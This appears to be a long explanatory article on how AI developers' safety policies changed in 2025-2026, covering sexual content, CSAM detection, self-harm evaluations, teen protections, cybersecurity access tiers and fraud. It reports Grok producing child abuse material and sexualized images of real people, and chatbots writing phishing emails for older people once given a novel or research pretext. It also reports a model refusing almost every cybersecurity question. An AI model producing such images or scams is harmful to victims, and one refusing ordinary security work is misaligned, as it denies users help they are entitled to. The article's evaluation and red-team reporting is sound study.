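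OpenAI's Instant models became looser on both gore and sexual content in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant's system card describes an additional filter as protection against graphic erotica, but mentions extra limits on gore only for users OpenAI believed to be under 18. An adult who asked for a gory scene in May 2026 was therefore more likely to notice the change than one who asked for an explicit sex scene.

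Gore scores also fell across several of OpenAI's reasoning models, while their scores on sexual content hardly changed. The claim that models have become looser on violent fiction therefore has somewhat better support than the claim that they have become looser on sexual content. But the gore scores measure policy violations, and the prompts may not all be fiction. A model could write battle scenes well and still lose points for describing injuries with no artistic purpose.

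Some of OpenAI's newer rules could make dark fiction harder to write. In late October 2026, the company announced violence safeguards that include limits on ChatGPT's reconstructions of past mass attacks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). These limits may affect a novelist who wants to re-create a real massacre in detail, though they would not apply to an invented battle.

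### Grok and sexual images of real people

For images of real people, consent matters more than explicitness. An explicit film of two consenting adults can be legal, and a fake picture of a classmate in underwear can do serious harm without showing any nudity. An image generator usually can't determine whether the person in an uploaded photograph has consented. Its developer can avoid most of the problem by making it refuse to undress or sexualize anyone in such a photograph, and few users would lose a legitimate use.

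xAI took a more permissive approach to sexual content than OpenAI. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which was known for its "Spicy" mode and weaker guardrails. In early 2026, people used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, as Thurrott reports. Axios describes two failures. Grok generated illegal child sexual abuse material when users asked for it, and after xAI issued a safety patch, users could still make sexualized images of people who had not consented.

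A permissive policy on adult content does not have to lead to such images, because a developer can allow erotica about invented adults and still block sexualized edits of real people's photographs. xAI's safeguards did not reliably enforce that distinction. The problem persisted after the patch, which suggests that fixing it required more than adding a single missing rule.

These reports are strong evidence that the product could do serious harm, but weaker evidence of a trend. They describe what users got Grok to produce, but include no matching test of an earlier version. They also concern images, so they do not show whether Grok's written fiction had become more explicit.

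The scandal over a competitor's loose safeguards seems to have helped keep OpenAI's product strict. According to Axios, it alarmed investors shortly before OpenAI gave up its adult mode. OpenAI would not have created the same tool, though, because its plan covered text and excluded explicit images.

### Sexual content involving minors

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec prohibited almost all sexual content involving minors. The model had to refuse whether the material was real or fictional, and it could not justify such material or suggest other ways to find it. The same rules applied to text in code or another language. In the Spec's example, the model must decline a request for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher.

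The rule did allow sex education and accounts of abuse that someone had suffered, as long as neither was graphic. A survivor could therefore describe what had happened and ask for help. Without this exception, the model might have refused to help some of the people the rule was meant to protect.

A ban this broad could hardly become stricter, so most of the later tightening was in detection and enforcement. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* described protections before and after a model's release, including classifiers that help keep sexual material involving minors out of the training data. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* proposed stronger shared standards in the United States.

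Meta also tightened its rules after a Reuters investigation into its internal policies on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors, according to AIChief's *OpenAI sets new safeguards for ChatGPT users under 18*.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material and a way of interrupting users who seek it. OpenAI developed the tool, an image classifier, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that collects reports of abuse. The classifier scores unfamiliar images to guide human reviewers, and OpenAI offers it free to vetted organizations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that it is the first widely available classifier with a specific signal for whether abuse material may be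 AI-generated.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. As an invented example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. This fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. By this estimate, the new tool would save reviewers time but miss about as many abusive images as the old one.

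Companies that tried the classifier each measured something different, so their reported results can't be ranked. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

ChatGPT now warns users who ask for material that sexualizes children, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). The warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the user to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours, but keeps the specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

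These measures changed what happens after a request more than they changed the model's answer, because the model already had to refuse. A 24-hour suspension is stricter for users who would previously have received only a refusal, but milder for those who would have been permanently banned. OpenAI consulted organizations that work to prevent abuse, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which helps explain why it combined a penalty with an offer of support.

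Stronger enforcement also makes mistakes more harmful. A survivor describing childhood abuse can rephrase a message that a model wrongly refuses. But if the new system mistakes that message for a request for abuse material, the survivor could lose the conversation and be locked out of ChatGPT for a day.

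## How has the handling of self-harm and of teenagers' requests changed?

Refusing to respond can harm a user who is in danger, so a model handling self-harm needs to withhold dangerous information while still helping the user. OpenAI's models became much better at this in October 2025, then improved and got worse again several times. OpenAI also wrote stricter rules for teenagers, but outside testers found that several of the new protections often failed.

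### Why refusals are a poor measure

A chatbot should not give a method to someone who asks how to end their life. But replying only "I can't help with that" may leave the person alone at a very bad moment. A better answer withholds the method, responds to the distress and directs the person to people who can help, such as a crisis line. A refusal count would record the bare refusal as a success, and a test that only looks for forbidden content would score both answers the same.

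In his review of the GPT-5.5 system card, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's tests on self-harm and mental health measure whether the model broke a policy, whereas he cares most about whether the answer helped or harmed the user.

Requests can also be ambiguous. A parent whose child has swallowed medication and a person considering an overdose might both ask how many tablets are dangerous. The parent urgently needs help, so refusing every such question could also lead to a death.

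A chatbot can do harm by encouraging a user's delusion or dependence, even if the user asked for nothing harmful. One user may believe that a television presenter is sending him secret messages and only want the chatbot to agree. Another may enjoy talking to it and gradually stop seeing her friends. OpenAI tests for these two problems under the names "mental health" and "emotional reliance".

Signs of danger may also emerge over several messages. A user might mention losing a job, later ask how to find a new home for a dog, and then ask for help with a farewell letter. Each message could be innocent, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. Tests of single requests can't show whether a model would detect that risk.

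### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts had advised on the work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August, using the not_unsafe score:

| Test | August version | October version | Reduction in failures |
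|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

The mental-health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August model broke OpenAI's policy in nearly three-quarters of these conversations.

The two largest gains are probably exaggerated, because OpenAI built the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests for this update around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each mishandle 20% of conversations, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only from the first model's failures, that model would score close to 0. The second model would fail about 20% of them and score about 0.8, even though it was no safer overall.

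OpenAI estimated that the update generally reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. That is a smaller improvement than on the two new tests, but a larger one than on self-harm. The self-harm tests predated the update, so their smaller gains are better evidence that the model had improved.

### Conversations with simulated users

A fixed test gives the model an existing conversation and grades its next answer. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI added dynamic tests, in which a simulated user talks with the model and reacts to its answers. The simulated user is realistic but adversarial and keeps pushing for a bad answer. If the model's fifth answer concedes a little, the simulated user can build on that before the sixth.

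OpenAI grades every answer in these conversations, not just the last. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. For self-harm, OpenAI has published these scores for its fast chat models:

| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.842 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |
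| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | 0.911 |

In the May card, the self-harm failure rate fell from 15.8% of messages for GPT-5.1 Instant to 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant, then rose to 7.6% and 8.7% for the next two models. GPT-5.2 Instant also improved on the dynamic mental-health test, from its predecessor's 0.818 to a perfect 1.000.

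As with OpenAI's other tests, scores from different cards are not comparable. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.924 in May but 0.816 in August, probably because OpenAI made the test harder. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant together for the August card, Sol scored 0.901 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.839.

The biggest improvement in the August card came with the June update. Failure rates fell on all three of OpenAI's self-harm tests, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Between the May and June updates, the rate fell from 14.8% to 3.3% in dynamic conversations, from 12.5% to 6.3% on the fixed text test, and from 10.6% to 6.2% on prompts that included an image.

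GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced that model in August. Sol kept almost all of the gain on the fixed text test, scoring 0.934 compared with 0.937. But in dynamic conversations its failure rate was 9.9%, three times that of the June update, which OpenAI called a statistically significant regression.

Because the score counts messages, it can make a model look safer than a user would find it. Suppose that a conversation has ten answers and that each has the same independent chance of breaking the policy. The probability that the whole conversation is free of breaches is:

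p = s^10

Here s is the score. For the June update, p = 0.967^10 ≈ 0.71. For GPT-5.6 Sol, p = 0.901^10 ≈ 0.35. In practice, a model that has given one bad answer is more likely to give another, so the true difference in p is probably smaller. But a difference of 0.066 in the score could still mean that many more conversations contain at least one bad answer.

The score for emotional reliance also fell from 0.987 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.965 for GPT-5.5 Instant, recovered to 0.988 with the May update, and dropped again to 0.961 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on adult sexual content fell and recovered at the same releases, possibly because the same training affected romantic conversations in both categories. However, the changes in emotional reliance were small, and OpenAI did not find them significant.

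Among the slower reasoning models, GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on the fixed self-harm test, but Mowshowitz saw no further improvement on self-harm or mental health in GPT-5.5. Progress has been uneven at Anthropic too, where Fable 5 had some regressions on suicide and self-harm in June 2026.

### A regression that did not appear in live use

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower self-harm score. In tests with real users before the launch, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In May, OpenAI had given almost the same account of GPT-5.5 Instant, whose emotional-reliance score had also fallen.

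The results may differ because most real users don't press a chatbot for harmful answers as the simulated users do, and because ChatGPT has safeguards outside the model. If so, the lower score would reflect a weakness that rarely affects anyone.

Alternatively, the live trial may have missed a real problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI compared 100,000 conversations with each model, and 100 of each model's conversations concerned self-harm. If the old model handled 3 of those badly and the new one 10, the failure rate would have more than tripled. But if the models were equally safe, 13 failures would still split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial, but ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the company could run a far larger trial than the one in this example.

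A live trial also depends on recognizing bad responses. Software can easily spot a message that describes a method of suicide, but an answer that overlooks a warning from twenty messages earlier is much harder to spot. Dynamic tests are meant to reveal this second kind of failure.

The live result is therefore reassuring about obvious failures but weak evidence about subtle ones. The people affected may be few but in great danger, so developers have good reason to take the lower test score seriously even when ordinary use looks normal.

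In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic tests. It also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognize it from several messages and calm the situation. Astra did significantly better than its predecessor. OpenAI then repeated the test with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations.

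OpenAI's October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna adds a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI lists it under health, alongside tests of medical advice, rather than with its tests for forbidden content.

### Separate rules for teenagers

Until late 2025, the clearest age-related rule in OpenAI's Model Spec was its ban on sexual content involving minors, which applies whatever the user's age. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In December, it added principles for users under 18 (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). In January 2026, it began using a model to predict users' ages and applying the stricter rules to those predicted to be minors. OpenAI has also released teen-safety policies for other developers to use in their products.

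OpenAI sets stricter limits for teenagers on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, among other subjects. It trains its models not to take part in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encourage dangerous challenges or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person.

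For teenagers, the rules on sexual content go beyond the ban on explicit erotica. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the updated principles rule out first-person sexual or violent roleplay "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit". A model could therefore write a restrained love scene for an adult novelist but would have to decline to act out a similar scene with a 16-year-old. It should also not suggest to a teenager that it has feelings for them, has a body or is conscious.

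On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. It adds instructions, classifiers and interface features to ChatGPT rather than using a separate model. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI tries to enroll young users automatically. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off.

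Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. The alerts contain only limited information, and parents can't read the conversations. This protects some of the teenager's privacy, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may not ask for help.

### The under-18 scores

Twelve days before that launch, OpenAI published its first scores for under-18 safety. The test prompts come from difficult real conversations, and OpenAI grades the answers by its stricter teen standards:

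| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.637 | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.789 | 0.865 | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
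| Self-harm | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |

Eating disorders were the weakest area. The June update broke the teen standards in 36.5% of conversations on the subject, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did so in 19.2%. A teenager may ask about calories, fasting or exercise and sound as if they have an ordinary interest in health, so the model has to detect a pattern even when nothing in the conversation is plainly forbidden.

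On OpenAI's sexual content tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly lower than the June update under the standards for adults, but slightly higher under the standards for teenagers (0.971, up from 0.962). That rise is too small to show that the model had become stricter with teenagers. The loosening for adults did not appear in the teen test, though the two tests use different prompts.

OpenAI reported gains for GPT-5.6 but no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. That is difficult to reconcile with the eating disorder scores, which rose from 0.635 to 0.808. If each score is simply the share of prompts passed, the test set must have more than 330 prompts, because a smaller set could not produce two rounded scores as close as 0.635 and 0.637. The rise would then be a net gain of at least 57 prompts, which would be significant even if the result had changed on every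 prompt (p ≈ 0.002). The scores may instead average repeated answers to fewer prompts, or OpenAI may have been referring only to the categories with smaller changes.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI had built teen safety into the later stages of Astra's training and tested the model with the under-18 protections in place. The improvement suggests that Astra follows the teen rules more consistently when ChatGPT recognizes the user as a teenager. The tests did not measure how Astra responds to teenagers whom ChatGPT takes for adults.

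### An outside test before and after the launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT's handling of teenagers in July and early August. After the August launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, after checking that the accounts were in the new teen mode. In October, having sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product was safe.

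Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. On mental health, however, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Institute thought necessary. The Institute also expects a product to pass at least 95% of its tests for each of five especially severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. Some protections had weakened since the launch.

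These results look very different from OpenAI's under-18 self-harm score of 0.987 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two tests measured different things. If an answer avoids all forbidden content but doesn't mention a crisis line, OpenAI's test might pass it, while the Institute would count it as a missed referral. The Institute also tested the finished product and covered several mental health conditions, not just self-harm.

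The Institute called the launch a natural experiment because it had tested the same prompts before and after. But OpenAI had also replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on August 6, around the end of the first round of tests. Both new models had scored lower than the June update in simulated conversations about self-harm, so some of the deterioration may have come from them rather than from the teen mode.

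OpenAI had advertised alerts for parents, less friend-like behavior and more help with learning. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI programs, said the new version did not behave very differently from the old one in any of these areas. For example, when testers treated ChatGPT like a person, it still talked like a friend.

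The alerts to parents were less reliable than a parent would expect. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alert arrived. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute inferred that the system responds more to a long history of such conversations than to the severity of a single message.

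Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms, which could upset families and discourage teenagers from speaking openly. But it works poorly in emergencies, because a teenager may describe a suicide plan in their first conversation. A parent who had linked the accounts and received no alert might assume that nothing was wrong.

Age detection also failed. Testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's age prediction also considers account age, activity times and usage patterns, so a real teenager's account might have been easier to identify than a tester's. Still, a stated age of 13 is strong evidence, and the system could reasonably have applied the teen rules until the user proved they were an adult.

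The Institute's overall rating is a judgment about which failures are tolerable. As with other campaign tests, the results don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use. The Institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it keeps editorial control. The comparison is still unusually useful because the Institute tested the product twice with the same prompts.

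The verdict may also be partly out of date. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, the day the Institute published its assessment. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to Luna on October 29.

### Should adults get the same protections?

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that by making a safer ChatGPT for teenagers, OpenAI has in effect admitted that it knows the ordinary version is harmful. Elgan also argues that the company leaves the harmful features on for adults because they are profitable.

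The case for giving adults the same protections as teenagers is stronger for some protections than for others. Adults can also be suicidal, delusional or dependent on a chatbot, and it is hard to see why a model should be worse at detecting danger in adults. OpenAI partly accepts this, since its rule against encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships applies at every age, and its October 2025 update covered ChatGPT's default model, not just teenagers' accounts.

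Restrictions on information and fiction are different because applying them to adults would block legitimate uses. A ban on all romantic roleplay would affect many adults who are in no danger. Adults may also buy alcohol and other goods that teenagers may not. Applying every teen rule to everyone would increase over-refusal and remove much of the reason for estimating users' ages.

On October 30, OpenAI announced a change that further separates how ChatGPT treats teenagers and adults. EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT will give users OpenAI classifies as teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even in conversations that seem harmless. A 15-year-old who asks how a lock works for a school project may get a less detailed answer than an adult would. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the plan also includes safeguards for users of all ages, and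 OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

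## How are requests about cybercrime and fraud handled?

ChatGPT can give more or less detail about security systems depending on the user's age. For adults who ask about computer security, the level of detail can also depend on whether OpenAI has vetted them or flagged their account as risky. OpenAI built this arrangement for cybersecurity in 2026 and has no equivalent for fraud, which its safety framework does not track as a severe risk.

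Company policies tend to forbid cybercrime and fraud together. Anthropic told Reuters, in a statement reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), that users may not create "scams, phishing or malware" with Claude. Phishing belongs to both categories because it tricks people into revealing passwords, bank details or other sensitive information.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI uses the same two capability thresholds for cybersecurity as for biology, High and Critical. On March 5, 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, already had them. In July, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High. In its tests, the two larger models could find software flaws and parts of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

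GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model rated Critical on September 3. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol was still rated High later that month. Both the Astra and Sol versions of GPT-6.2, which came out on November 17, were rated Critical, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

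Crossing these thresholds did not lead OpenAI to refuse all questions about hacking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI sorted cyber requests into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | How OpenAI trained the model to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual-use | Educational or legitimate security work that someone could misuse | Help as much as possible |
| High-risk dual-use | Complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, without destructive or harmful behavior | Generally help, with extra controls outside the model |
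| Harmful actions | Malware, stolen credentials or destruction on other people's systems | Refuse, or steer away from practical guidance |

This is much more permissive than OpenAI's approach to biology, where it trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. OpenAI's reason for allowing more in cybersecurity is that defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers. In July, it added that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would let defenders repair systems first. That argument was weaker for Astra, which is much better at exploitation than GPT-5.6. OpenAI had said that the defenders' opportunity might narrow as models improved.

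The controls outside the model changed quickly. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI moved suspicious users to a less capable model. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, it began to block individual messages, but only for some customers, mainly businesses whose conversations it does not store and so can't investigate later. For most other users, it monitored activity and acted against accounts afterwards.

By July, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol stopped roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, according to OpenAI. The company acknowledged that the safeguards could get in the way of harmless users, and let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It also added activation classifiers, which look for warning signs in a model's internal processing as it writes. If a classifier finds any, the answer pauses for a second check of whether the content is harmful.

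### Malicious requests across generations

The trained models had become stricter before the cyber thresholds applied to them. OpenAI tested three generations of its reasoning models on difficult cyber requests, some from real conversations and some synthetic, with these not_unsafe scores:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
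| Synthetic conversations | 0.930 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

On the real conversations, unsafe answers fell from 13.4% with the first model to 3.4% with the second, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and then to 2.2% with the third. GPT-5.2 Thinking did not have the safeguards for High capability, so the threshold can't have directly triggered most of the improvement, although OpenAI may have been preparing for it. ITPro reports that OpenAI planned to train models to refuse harmful cyber requests while still allowing educational uses, and that it announced this alongside a trusted access program for security customers.

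These scores don't measure how many legitimate requests the models refused, so they can't confirm whether OpenAI succeeded in training GPT-5.4 Thinking to avoid unnecessary refusals and excessive caveats.

OpenAI seems to have tightened restrictions between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 almost entirely outside the model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.987 for nonviolent illicit behavior. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.5 withheld unsafe help in 57.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 59.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet OpenAI reported ten times as much blocking for this release. If a user's question about security stopped getting an answer in July, a filter had probably blocked it.

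Astra itself withheld unsafe help in 91.5% of the same jailbreak cases, compared with 87.5% for GPT-6 Luna and 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol. As in the violence test, using older attacks exaggerates the gain. But half of the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize familiar attacks.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its outer safeguards switched on. Known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. These tests are better evidence about the product than the model-only scores, though OpenAI set the criteria for failure itself.

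While preparing the next release, GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen and adjusted how both models handled high-risk requests. Mowshowitz says this partly fixed the problem. The summary he quotes does not separate cybersecurity from other subjects, so some or all of the decline may have been in biology, where SecureBio had found a lapse in an early version.

### One request, three answers

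Suppose three people ask Astra to write a program that exploits a flaw in a web server, to prove that the flaw is dangerous. Such a program is called a proof-of-concept exploit, and security teams often write them to decide which flaws to repair first.

GPT-6 Astra will probably explain a security flaw to someone with an ordinary account and help repair it, but decline to write an exploit. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* likewise reports that code review and patching were available at launch, while proof-of-concept exploits were blocked.

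The second person belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity, and will probably get the exploit. OpenAI planned to offer advanced security work to a group of testers first and then extend it through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's systems have flagged the third person's account as higher-risk. For such accounts, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter policy, also learned in training, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use help an ordinary user would get. This person might not even get a detailed explanation of the flaw.

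OpenAI measured how much difference vetted access makes by counting the share of security tasks that each model completed:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorized simulated attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A model can fail a task because it refuses, a filter blocks it, or it lacks the skill. Lack of skill can't explain most of the failures here, because the same model succeeds far more often when its user has Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed 100% of the tasks in finding, analyzing and repairing flaws.

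From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, completion rates on the same tasks fell slightly for ordinary users and rose for vetted ones. The declines for ordinary users may be due to chance, but they occurred even though Astra was the more capable model.

Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of the advanced cyber requests in a separate test. OpenAI trains separate models for such work. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Daybreak gained a second, higher tier for it in August. That tier's model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced requests in an internal test, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

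A successor followed on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds exploitable flaws, develops fixes, and is trained to stay within the scope researchers set. With a model like this, OpenAI relies less on the wording of a request and more on whether the user has permission to test a particular system.

Outside the trusted access program, the automated monitors are stricter than the model's training. They block large-scale automated searches for flaws and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together. OpenAI also looks for patterns across a user's sessions, because someone could split an attack into steps that each look acceptable.

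The same pattern may come from a criminal or from a student fascinated by security. OpenAI can restrict or ban the account, but because of this uncertainty it can also invite the user to apply for trusted access. It concedes that acting against whole accounts is imprecise when the subject has so many legitimate uses.

### Who can get vetted?

Vetted access works best for people who can easily prove who they are and why they need help. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting GPT-6 Cyber is a practical response to its abilities. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are among the organizations using the model. But O'Shei objects that these companies depend on open-source software, much of it the work of independent maintainers without corporate security budgets. Automated tools can send those maintainers a stream of newly discovered flaws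 while the maintainers have no access to the best model for repairing them.

The complaint applies more to the specialized models than to Daybreak as a whole. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and request access, though availability is expanding in phases. An independent maintainer may be able to get Daybreak Blue, which covers most ordinary repair work. Users must also turn on stronger account security, because an attacker who stole an account could do everything its owner could. O'Shei also warns that a head start for selected defenders does not last, because equally capable models will eventually be widely available.

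Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, restrict the most capable cyber configurations of their models (Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to separate access tiers. How much ordinary users can do without that access varies by company. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, refused almost every cybersecurity question in Vals AI's test, while OpenAI's public models continued to help with everyday security work.

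### Why scam messages are hard to refuse

A user might ask a chatbot to write an email that invites older residents to a new lunch club, asks them to reply by Friday and includes a link. This is ordinary publicity unless the club doesn't exist, in which case the email may be the start of a fraud. The chatbot usually has no way to find out whether the club exists.

Fraud differs from most of the other categories because a scam message is harmful for its false claims, and the evidence that they are false is outside the conversation. The message's urgency, flattery and requests to click are also common in legitimate marketing. Instructions for making a weapon, by contrast, are dangerous whoever reads them, and malware can do damage whatever its author says about it.

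When someone asks about a virus, a model can give a safe completion by explaining the general science and leaving out the laboratory details. This approach doesn't help much with fraud, because something like a fake fundraising email often has no separate harmful part to remove. The model can write the email, refuse, or offer something else, such as advice on recognizing scams.

Some of the help that criminals want doesn't involve writing the scam itself. Three people who had escaped or left forced labor in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there for translation, roleplay and writing believable replies to victims' questions, as Carrier Management also reports. A request to translate a friendly message looks much the same whether it comes from a scammer or someone in a long-distance relationship.

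Vetted access would be a poor way to prevent fraud. Almost anyone might need a persuasive email, so a developer would have to check the identity of nearly every user, and a verified name would not prove that the charity a user claimed to represent was real. Vetting would be more practical for exploits, because only a small share of users need a working one and many of them can point to an employer or a profession.

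A capability threshold would also be difficult to define. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm that a model's help could make possible, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, but people could write convincing scams long before chatbots existed. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, led an earlier study in which emails written by ChatGPT were as effective as human ones at getting university students to click. Chatbots help criminals mainly by producing endless variations quickly and at almost no cost. That advantage grows gradually, with no obvious point at which a model becomes dangerous.

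### The Reuters phishing test

The most detailed public test of fraud requests is Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025). Reporters asked six chatbots to write emails that would deceive older people: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek.

When the request made clear that the goal was fraud, five of the six models mostly refused. Grok wrote an email appeal for an invented charity and, unprompted, suggested making it more urgent. It also warned against using the email in real life.

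The refusals were easy to overcome. All the chatbots wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext, such as a claim that the user was researching phishing or writing a novel. The pretexts took no technical skill, but they led to very different results from direct requests.

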